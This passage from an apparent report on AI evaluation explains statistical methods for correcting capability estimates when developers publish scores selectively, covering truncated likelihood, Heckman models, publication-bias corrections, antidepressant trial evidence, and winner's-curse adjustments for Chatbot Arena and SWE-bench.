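So far, the new agreements do little to fill the gaps in capability data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors will mostly examine whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The review could show that a test was badly designed, but it would not necessarily supply the scores that OpenAI left out of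 its announcements.

### What to infer from silence

A reader can draw a conclusion even when a developer publishes nothing about a test. Economists have studied this kind of inference since at least 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can stay silent about a product's quality but can't lie about it.

Suppose that developers have tested all 200 models in the running example, that everyone knows this, and that publishing costs nothing. If readers assume that an unpublished model has the average score of 55, every developer whose model scored higher gains by publishing. The remaining models then average 47.0, so developers whose models scored between 47.0 and 55 also gain by publishing. This lowers the average of the unpublished models to 41.3, and another round lowers it to 36.7. The process, known as *unravelling*, continues until only the developer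 of the lowest-scoring model has nothing to gain by publishing. A rational reader will therefore take an unpublished result to be the worst possible one.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if readers don't know whether the seller has any information. Developers with bad results can stay silent because readers can't tell their models from untested ones. If each model had a 50% chance of being tested, developers would publish scores above about 52.2. Readers would expect the silent models to average 52.2, so a developer with that score would gain nothing by publishing it. If the chance of testing were 90%, the cut-off would fall to about 46.0.

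Threshold-only reporting is simpler because the cut-off is fixed. Suppose that developers publish every pass at 60 and no failures, and that chance alone determined which half of the 200 models they tested. Of the 100 tested models, 31 passed. The silent models are the 69 that failed, which average 49.9, and the 100 untested ones, which average 55:

(69 × 49.9 + 100 × 55) / 169 = 52.9

In general, let q be the chance that a model was tested, F the share of models below the threshold, and m their average score. The expected score of a silent model is:

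((1 − q) × μ + q × F × m) / (1 − q + q × F)

The table applies this formula for different values of q. The last column assumes the opposite publication rule, in which developers publish only clearances below 60 and withhold results for models that reached the danger threshold. The formula is the same, except that F and m describe the models above 60.

| Chance that the model was tested | Expected score if only passes appear | Expected score if only clearances appear |
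|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 50% | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| 90% | 50.6 | 63.4 |
| 100% | 49.9 | 66.4 |

A missing result should lower the capability estimate if developers use the test for marketing, and raise it if the test measures dangerous capabilities. The effect is stronger for danger tests here because only 31% of the models reach the threshold, so a model that was certainly tested but has no published result belongs to a small and unusually capable group.

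The analyst has to estimate q from other evidence. If a developer reported a benchmark for nine of its last ten models, it probably also ran it on the next one, so the lack of a published result is informative. If only one developer has ever used a benchmark, the lack of results from other developers means almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that a developer's decision to test a model does not depend on the model's ability. If developers skip tests they expect their models to fail, the untested models will average less than 55, and the expected score of a model with no published result will be below 52.9.

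An observer who sees only the published passes can't tell an untested model from one whose developer withheld a pass. Suppose developers tested all 200 models but published only a random half of the passes. The models without a published pass would again comprise 138 below 60 and 31 above it, with an average of 52.9, because in both cases a model above 60 has a 50% chance of appearing as a pass and a model below 60 has none.

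People often draw weaker conclusions from silence than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment. One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another then guessed the number. The first earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate.

Participants reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Those who had to guess the withheld numbers guessed too high on average, but they became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. Readers of AI announcements rarely get such feedback, because withheld scores usually stay unpublished.

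Requiring disclosure does not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, the same economists required participants to reveal the number but let them present it as a long string of numbers that readers had to add up. Participants chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because readers made systematic mistakes. A safety report of several hundred pages could have a similar effect, even if it contains every result.

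### Making selection visible

A developer can remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of tests before it runs them. The list should include the model versions, the tests, the number of attempts, the thresholds and a date for publishing the results. If a result does not appear by that date, readers know that the developer planned the test and can take the missing result into account. The list can't rule out selection completely, because a developer could try the tests privately first and list only those that went well.

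The number tested is less informative than the full list but easier to provide. Subtracting the number published from the number tested gives the number of missing results, even if the developer withholds some passes as well as the failures.

STREAM, one of several proposed standards for reporting evaluations, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a report should give details such as the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the number of runs. It should also state which results would show that a model does or does not have a dangerous capability, what evidence would disprove the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Advance registration makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing a score.

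In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary for each model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives every score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. It also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The framework calls for a clear procedure for challenging the developer's claims.

Despite the similar name, Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards are a separate project. They combine existing records automatically, flag missing settings, and show whether a score came from the developer or an outsider. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, and they would need another system to register evaluations in advance.

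| Standard | How it helps to reveal selection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Asks for the number of runs and whether the developer fixed its criteria in advance | Tests that the developer ran but left out of the report |
| EvalCards | Shows empty fields for safety tests and outside assessments | Whether an empty field means "not tested" or "not published" |
| Evaluation Cards | Shows missing settings and who reported each score | Results that nobody has published |

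Dhar and colleagues provide an example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, with "N.A." throughout the safety section. A reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests on the model or ran some and didn't report them. Replacing "N.A." with two options, "not run" and "run but not published", would settle the question when developers answer honestly.

The same distinction can be made for hazardous results. A third party that has seen the confidential details could confirm how many tests the developer ran and how many results it withheld, without describing the tests. If the third party also confirmed how many of the withheld results were above the danger threshold, an analyst could enter each withheld result as a bound.

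## Correcting for results that were never published

If a developer reveals neither how many models it tested nor which results it withheld, the analyst has to make an assumption about how the scores are distributed, the publication rule, or the developer's reasons for publishing.

### Exact scores for the passes only

Suppose the developers in the running example publish exact scores for the 62 passes and say nothing about other models. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) traces this problem to Francis Galton, who estimated the average and spread of horses' running times from records that omitted the slow times. Ronald Fisher later solved it with maximum likelihood.

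With the factor given earlier for truncated samples, the log-likelihood for normally distributed scores is:

log L = [sum over passes of log(φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ)] − 62 × log(1 − Φ((60 − μ)/σ))

If the analyst knows that σ is 10, the best estimate of μ is the value that makes the expected average of the passing scores equal their actual average. This follows from the equations in *Algorithm for the maximum likelihood estimation of the parameters* (2014). The earlier formula for the expected score of a model that passed gives the expected average for any μ. *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit using a Truncated Normal Distribution* (2019) points out that no formula gives μ directly, so the analyst has to find it by trying different values.

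| Group mean μ | Expected average of the passes |
|---|---|
| 45 | 64.4 |
| 50 | 65.3 |
| 55 | 66.4 |
| 60 | 68.0 |

The passing scores average 66.4, which gives an estimate of 55 for the group mean. Near this estimate, a one-point change in the group mean moves the average of the passing scores by only 0.27 points, so a small sampling error in that average becomes a large error in the estimate. The estimate's standard error is 2.5 points, but it would have been 0.87 if the developers had also released the number of failures.

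The estimated mean is much less precise if the analyst also has to estimate σ from the same 62 scores, with its standard error rising to about 10 points. The passing scores have a standard deviation of 5.2, with a sampling error of about 0.6. If their standard deviation were 5.8 and their average stayed the same, the best-fitting group would have a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 17. If it were 4.6, the group would have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 7.

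When both the mean and the spread are unknown, there may even be no estimate, as *Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2023) notes. In the running example, this would happen if the standard deviation of the passes were at least as large as their average distance above the threshold, 6.4 points, because the likelihood would then keep rising as μ fell. An analyst should therefore take σ from another source, such as an earlier group of models whose scores are all public.

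An unknown threshold does less harm. The lowest published score can be used as an estimate of it, and in the running example that score would be only about 0.14 points above the true threshold of 60 on average. *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds* (2026) shows that this kind of error is inversely proportional to the number of scores, so it shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

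### Labels for the passes only

Without exact scores, the estimate depends on the number tested, N, as noted earlier. If the developers published every pass, the mean is:

μ = 60 + 10 × Φ⁻¹(62/N)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0.

| Number tested | Pass rate | Φ⁻¹ of the pass rate | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.31 | 63.1 |
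| 200 | 31% | −0.50 | 55.0 |
| 400 | 15.5% | −1.02 | 49.8 |

An analyst who knows only that the developers tested between 100 and 400 models can therefore narrow the mean only to between 49.8 and 63.1, and sampling error would widen that range.

Exact scores can be used to check a claim about how many models were tested. With σ known, the 62 scores give a 95% interval for the mean of about 50 to 60, which corresponds to between 130 and 380 tested models. If the developers claimed to have tested only 70, either the claim or the assumed distribution would probably be wrong.

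### Weighting by the publication rule

Now suppose the developers publish every pass and a random half of the failures, leaving 62 passes and 69 failures. The published scores average 57.7. An analyst who has only the pass/fail labels sees a pass rate of 47% and estimates the mean at 59.3.

If the analyst knows the publication rule, the correction is simple. Each published result counts as 1 divided by its probability of publication, so a pass counts once and a failure twice:

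- exact scores: (62 × 66.4 + 2 × 69 × 49.9) / 200 = 55.0
- labels: 62 / (62 + 2 × 69) = 31%, which gives a mean of 55.0

This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*. It can't correct for pass-only publication, because there are no published failures to count more than once. It also becomes imprecise when publication is rare. If the developers published only one failure in 20, about seven failures would have to represent all 138, and the standard error of the label-based estimate would be 2.4 points instead of 1.1.

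The weighting also relies on the published failures being typical of all failures, which they won't be if developers are more willing to publish a near miss than a very low score. For example, if the withheld failures average 5 points lower than the published ones, the weighted average of the exact scores will be about 1.7 points too high.

Finding out the rule is harder, because it cannot be inferred from the published labels. The table shows what the same 62 passes and 69 failures imply under four different rules.

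| Share of failures published | Implied number tested | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 | 59.3 |
| 50% | 200 | 55.0 |
| 25% | 338 | 51.0 |
| 10% | 752 | 46.1 |

All four rows fit the labels perfectly, so more labels of the same kind would not help the analyst choose between them.

### Heckman's two-equation model

The economist James Heckman proposed estimating the publication rule and the scores together. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1979, studied wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have a job. For AI results, the two equations would be:

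score: y = b₀ + b₁x + u

publication: the developer publishes if g₀ + g₁x + g₂w + v > 0

Here x is an attribute, such as the release date, that may affect both the score and whether it is published, and w affects publication but not the score. The terms u and v cover everything else. They are normally distributed with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that developers tend to publish scores that are better than x would predict.

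The average of u among the published models is then not zero, and the expected published score is:

E(y | published) = b₀ + b₁x + ρσ × λ, where λ = φ(k)/Φ(k) and k = g₀ + g₁x + g₂w

The value of λ is close to 0 for a model whose results were almost certain to be published, and grows as publication becomes less likely. An ordinary regression on the published scores leaves λ out. Selection bias is therefore a case of a missing explanatory variable, which the analyst can estimate and put back in three steps:

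1. Fit a probit model of whether each model's score was published, using x and w for all models, including those with no published score.
2. Calculate λ for each published model.
3. Regress the published scores on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients no longer contain the selection bias.

For example, suppose an auditor picks 100 of the 200 models at random and presses their developers to publish. Developers publish the scores of 80% of these models but only 30% of the others. If ρ is 0.6, the published scores average 57.1 in the pressed group and 62.0 in the other group. The corresponding values of λ are 0.35 and 1.16. A line through these two points rises by 6 points per unit of λ and reaches 55.0 when λ is 0, which is the average readers would see if developers published every score. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 points.

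The auditor's random choice is the variable w. Without such a variable, the analyst can separate the effect of x on the score from its effect on publication only by using the slight curve in λ. Between publication rates of 30% and 80%, λ is almost linear in k. In this example, its largest departure from a straight line amounts to about 0.3 points of score, which is far too small to measure with 200 models.

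It is hard to think of a convincing w for AI developers:

- A legal duty to publish would raise the publication rate, but such a duty would probably apply to the largest developers, which also tend to have the best models.
- A policy of secrecy lowers the publication rate, but developers with a strong model have more to protect.
- Outside testing makes results public regardless of the developer's wishes, but evaluators often choose models because they are capable.

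A poor choice of w introduces its own bias. If the auditor had pressed the larger developers, and their models averaged 57 while the others averaged 55, the method would estimate the overall mean at 57.9 instead of 56.

Step 1 also requires a list of the models whose results were not published, along with their attributes. Without that list, as Heckman notes, the analyst needs outside information about the probability that a result is published, such as the number of models tested.

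When he applied the method to data on 1,735 married women, he found strong evidence of selection bias in estimates of the hours they worked but little in estimates of their wages. After his preferred corrections, the estimates implied that a 1% rise in wages would increase working hours by 4.5%, which he thought was too large.

### What a jump at the threshold can reveal

Researchers who combine the results of many studies face a similar problem, because journals often prefer statistically significant findings. In 1992, the statistician Larry Hedges modelled the probability that a result is published as depending on which range its p-value falls in. Researchers can estimate these probabilities together with the true effects by maximum likelihood.

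Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, worked out what data can determine the publication rule. If p(y) is the probability that a result y is published, the density of published results is:

f(y | published) = p(y) × f(y) / E[p(y)]

If the publication probability p is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, this is the truncated likelihood. Doubling p everywhere doesn't change the likelihood, because the factor of 2 cancels. The published results can therefore reveal at most the relative rate of publication. They might show that passes are twice as likely to be published as failures, but not whether the rates are 100% and 50% or 20% and 10%. The relative rate is enough to correct the average.

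Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, an earlier version of the article, also show how to estimate this ratio from a jump in the published results. If the density of all scores is smooth, it is almost the same just above the threshold as just below it, so:

(published density just above) / (published density just below) = p(just above) / p(just below)

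This method requires many exact scores on both sides of the threshold. With half the failures withheld, the running example has about 13 published scores between 60 and 62 and about 7 between 58 and 60. The observed ratio is 1.8, but its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 4.5, so the analyst can't rule out that there was no selection. With 2,000 models, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.4.

A jump at the threshold can also appear when developers publish every model's score. If a model scores 59 and its developer adjusts the prompt until it reaches the threshold of 60, there will be too few scores just below the threshold and too many at or just above it. Weighting the remaining failures more heavily would then be the wrong correction.

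Repeating the tests is another way to estimate how much publication favors passes. Suppose an outsider reruns the test on every model with a published score, and the two runs have independent and equally large measurement errors. If every original result were published, a pass followed by a failure would be exactly as likely as a failure followed by a pass. With an error standard deviation of 3 points, the running example would produce about 12 pairs of each kind. Withholding half the original failures would leave about 12 of the first kind and 6 of the second. The ratio of 2 is again the probability that a pass is published divided by the probability that a failure is.

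The outsider must publish every rerun, whatever its result. Each rerun should also use new questions of the same kind, because reusing the original questions repeats much of the original test's error and yields few pairs with different verdicts.

If no one has repeated the tests, comparing precise studies with imprecise ones may reveal selective publication. Without selection, the two groups should have similar averages, with more noise in the imprecise studies. If the imprecise studies have a higher average, selective publication may be the reason. This assumes that study size is unrelated to the true effect, which is doubtful for AI benchmarks because short tests often contain the hardest problems.

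### An application to economics experiments

Andrews and Kasy applied the method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. Using the replications, they estimated that statistically insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The original results alone gave a similar estimate of 3.8%. After correction, the 95% confidence intervals of 12 studies included zero, up from two.

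The 2.9% estimate reflects the chance that a result was both published and chosen for replication, because the replication team chose the most important significant finding from each paper. An analyst who checks only the headline scores of AI models would also get an estimate that combines the effect of publication with the effect of the analyst's own choice of scores.

The correction can also change an average substantially. In the 2017 version of their paper, Andrews and Kasy used about a thousand estimates from 37 studies of how minimum wages affect employment. Without correction, the estimates implied that a 10% higher minimum wage reduces employment by 0.41%. Correcting for selection lowered this to 0.18%. But with only 22 estimates of how deworming affects children's weight, they could not tell whether selection favoured significant or insignificant results, and many collections of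 AI results are about this small.

An analyst who has a publication rule can also use it to correct a single noisy score. Andrews and Kasy estimate the true value as the one for which the published result would be the median of all results that could have been published. Suppose developers publish every score that meets a passing threshold of 60 and one in ten of those that fall short, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3.

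| Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 61 | 58.1 |
| 65 | 64.8 |
| 70 | 70.0 |

Only scores close to the threshold change much, because a model with a true score well above it, near 70, would almost never have failed. The correction removes only the bias from selective publication, so if the model had seen the test questions during training, the corrected score would still be too high.

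### The missing antidepressant trials

The best evidence on selective publication comes from drug trials, where researchers were able to obtain the unpublished results. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to use for a US marketing application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must report the results to it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

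| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, when the true figure was 51%. According to the FDA's data, the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.37 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones.

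The average was 0.31 across all trials but 0.41 in the journal articles. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised it from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase arose because the journals reported some of the published trials more favourably than the FDA did, for example by highlighting an outcome that the researchers had not chosen in advance as the main one.

Weighting does not correct this second kind of bias. About 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others were published in some form. Weighting the published trials by the inverse of these rates gives the correct share of positive trials, 51%, when the FDA's verdicts are used. It still gives 86% with the journals' verdicts, because 11 of the trials reported as successes were not. An analyst of AI results therefore needs to know both how many results the developer withheld and whether it changed the test, the scoring rule or the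 threshold after seeing the results.

A common check for unpublished results is the *funnel plot*, which compares the results of small and large studies, but it can miss them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible sign that small trials gave better results for any of the 12 drugs, even though up to 67% of a drug's trials were unpublished. One possible reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

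The count of unpublished trials depends on what counts as publication. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in articles that combined several trials. Most of those articles did not address whether the drug worked better than a placebo. An AI developer that publishes only an average over many benchmarks can hide a poor result in the same way.

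Reporting of antidepressant trials later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials whose published conclusions agreed with the FDA's rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones, and the exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The United States had tightened its requirements for registering and reporting trials in the meantime, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement they caused.

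AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so the antidepressant figures can't provide a publication rule for AI developers. But they show that it is realistic to assume a rule under which failures are less than half as likely to be published as passes.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the analyst can't defend any publication rule, they can justify only a range of estimates. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for this around 1990. The analyst fills in the missing results with the lowest possible values and then with the highest, and adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

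Suppose the developers publish exact scores for the 62 passes and 69 of the failures, and readers know that they tested 200 models. The published scores average 57.7, and 69 are missing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group mean must lie between:

(131 × 57.7 + 69 × 0) / 200 = 37.8 and (131 × 57.7 + 69 × 100) / 200 = 72.3

| Assumption about the missing scores | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
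| Between 0 and 100 | 37.8 | 72.3 |
| All below 60 | 37.8 | 58.5 |
| No higher on average than the published scores | 37.8 | 57.7 |
| As in the previous row, and at least 40 on average | 51.6 | 57.7 |

None of these ranges requires a normal distribution, and adding more models would not narrow them if the same share of scores were missing. They do not include sampling error, so a range for a broader population of models would be slightly wider.

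The bounds still require a limit on the number of models tested. If the developers publish only the 62 passes and may have tested any number of models, the lower bound is practically zero. If readers know that the developers tested no more than 400, the lower bound is 10.3. Bounds this wide are of little use for forecasting, but they show how much a narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst varies an assumption to find the point at which the conclusion changes. Suppose an analyst has the labels for the 62 passes and 69 failures and wants to know whether the group mean is above 50. With σ equal to 10, the mean is above 50 unless developers published fewer than about 21% of their failures. Readers can then judge whether a rate that low is plausible, without having to accept one exact rate.

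The analyst should also vary the other doubtful assumptions in this calculation. For example, if σ could be anywhere from 8 to 12, the analyst should repeat the calculation across that range. A conclusion that holds under every plausible combination of assumptions is more useful than a precise estimate that depends on one combination.

### Which method to use

The table lists the methods in the order an analyst should consider them. Methods near the top rely more on recorded facts and less on assumptions about developers' behaviour.

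| Order | Method | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Censored regression | The number tested, and assurance that every missing score is on the same side of a known threshold | Wrong shape for the unseen scores |
| 2 | Weighting | Published results of every kind, and a documented publication rule | The withheld results differ from the published ones that represent them |
| 3 | Truncated likelihood | All exact scores on one side of the threshold, and σ from another source | Small errors in the shape or σ become large errors in the mean |
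| 4 | Publication-bias model | Hundreds or thousands of exact scores on both sides of the threshold, or independent reruns of all published results | Developers adjusted results instead of withholding them |
| 5 | Heckman's model | Attributes of all models, including unpublished ones, and a variable that affects only publication | The variable also affects the score |
| 6 | Bounds and sensitivity analysis | The number tested, or a limit on it | The range is too wide to support a decision |

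The best first step is often to ask the developer how many models it tested, since a truthful answer may make the first method possible. An analyst who uses any of the first five methods should still vary its main assumption and report the resulting range. If two methods give different answers, it is better to find out which assumption causes the disagreement than to average the answers, which would hide it.

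## Correcting for the best of several results having been chosen

A developer may test several versions of a model, or run one version several times, and publish only the highest score. Because scores are noisy, luck probably raised the highest one, so using it unadjusted overestimates the model's capability. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The correction for a truncated sample does not fix this, because it assumes a fixed cut-off, whereas here a score is published only if it is higher than the others.

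### How large the error is

Suppose that a developer tests N equally good variants, and that their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest error is below x standard errors only if all N errors are, which has probability Φ(x)^N. Its average is therefore:

e(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

The last column of the table converts this into points for the running example's measurement error of 3 points.

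| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the highest score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

If ten variants all have a true score of 55 and the developer publishes the highest result, the published score will be 59.6 on average. An analyst who knows there were ten equal variants can subtract the extra 4.6 points.

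The errors are usually correlated, because the variants tend to answer the same questions and an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, it is half as large as in the table.

### Better variants and lucky ones

Variants usually differ in ability as well as luck. Suppose the ten variants' true scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measurement error is still 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the highest of the ten averages 62.7, or 7.7 points above the mean. True differences account for 16/25 of the variance, so on average 4.9 of those 7.7 points come from ability and 2.8 from luck.

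If the developer releases the variant it chose, the published score is 2.8 points too high. The other 4.9 points are a real improvement over the average variant, and users get that improvement. But if the developer releases a typical variant under the winner's score, the score is 7.7 points too high, as it is when used to estimate the average of all ten variants.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also distinguishes the chosen option's true value from that of the best option available. In the example, the best of the ten variants has an average true score of 61.2, so choosing by measured score gives the developer a variant that is a little over a point worse. An analyst estimating the released model's capability needs the chosen variant's true score, 59.9.

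The right correction depends on which of these values the analyst wants and how much the options differ. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of experiments comparing versions of a product, no method was best for every purpose. Leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best when the real differences between versions were large, but when they were small, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another.

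### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into Arena Scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The abstract of the paper's conference version does not name the developer with 27 variants, but adds that the developer then made one model public, which ranked second.

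Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They did not see the private variants' scores, so they used simulations and a live experiment to estimate how much a developer could gain.

The simulation drew variants from a distribution with an average Arena Score of 1200 and recorded the highest score. The paper gives two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. The first result would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

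In the live experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

If the reported margins are 95% intervals, each of the identical copies had a standard error of about 11 points. Two such copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The operators similarly objected that the intervals overlap. But a developer that can publish the higher of the two scores benefits from such chance differences. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

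LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a much lower estimate of the bias. LMArena simulated identical models using real Arena data and found that the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

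The objection is sound if the developer releases the variant it tested, but the 11-point gain depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error would be √3 times larger and the gain would be about 19 points. With the standard error of the Aya-Vision-8B copies, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points.

The operators also argue that new votes soon remove the bias. But if the original votes still count, an equal number of new ones will only halve the bias. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove it at once.

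Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in Arena and publicly released a different one. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the released version as a separate entry. Correcting the customized model's score for luck could not have produced an estimate for the released version.

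### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the policy had been public for over a year. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, published rules in March 2024 that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw. But LMArena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear.

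It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, cover more models. Any model tested anonymously before release has its score marked as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, however many variants the developer tried.

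A developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an earlier version of the rules dated April 30, already contained this requirement.

Singh and colleagues had also recommended publishing every private variant's score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena still allows several variants when it has capacity, and gives the results only to the developer. A reader can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not how many variants the developer tested.

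### Estimating the winner's luck by resampling

When all the competing results are public, an analyst can estimate the winner's luck from the results themselves. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*. A bootstrap imitates repeating a test by drawing tasks at random from those already in it. Here N is the number of tasks, and the analyst needs every model's result on every task. The procedure has six steps:

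1. Draw m tasks at random, where m is smaller than N. The same task may come up more than once. Keep all the models' results on each task drawn.
2. Rank the models by their scores on these m tasks.
3. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the m tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N tasks by a factor of √(N/m).
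6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give an adjustment for second place and every other rank.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which covered 173 systems tested on 500 real software problems. They set m to N^0.9, or 268. The adjustment for first place was 1.12 points, which means the winner's average excess was about 1.5 points before rescaling. Because two systems tied for first, each received the average of the adjustments for the first two places, 0.90 points, which lowered their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

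An ordinary bootstrap, which draws N tasks each time, underestimates the bias when models are tied or nearly tied. Two models with the same true ability will usually get slightly different scores by chance. The resamples are centered on this difference as if it were real, so the model that was lucky in the original test wins too many of them. More tasks do not help, because the chance difference and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate.

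Drawing fewer tasks makes the resampling noise larger than the accidental difference, so the two models win about equally often, as equal models should. For two equally good models with independent results, the true bias is 0.56 standard errors, but the ordinary bootstrap estimates it at 0.40 on average. Drawing 268 of 500 tasks raises the average estimate to 0.46, and it approaches 0.56 as the share of tasks drawn shrinks.

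The method assumes a fixed set of models, scores with a lower and an upper limit, and tasks drawn independently at random from a larger population. The models' results on a task may be correlated in any way, because each draw keeps them together. The proof that the method removes most of the bias on large benchmarks also assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues describe this as an idealisation of models that are too close to tell apart.

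Real tasks often come in clusters. The SWE-bench Verified problems, for example, come from only 12 software projects. Resampling whole projects instead of single tasks raised the adjustment for first place only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

### How well the correction works

The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. For each system, Xu and colleagues calculated a range that contained its rank in at least 80% of the resamples. They grouped systems whose ranges shared a rank, which put 13 of the 173 systems in the leading group. With 95% ranges, the group would contain 24.

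The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. An analyst who treats each new record as progress may therefore be mistaking luck for improvement.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. If the models stay the same, halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

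To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models and corrected their scores on one half, then measured the winner's score again on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Both errors are larger than they would be on the complete benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks raises the bias by about 40%.

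They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every model's true score. The table compares four ways of correcting the winner's score. *Sample splitting* estimates the bias from the gap between scores on the two halves of the test, and *empirical Bayes* moves every score towards the group average.

| Correction | Average error, in points | Typical size of the error, in points |
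|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
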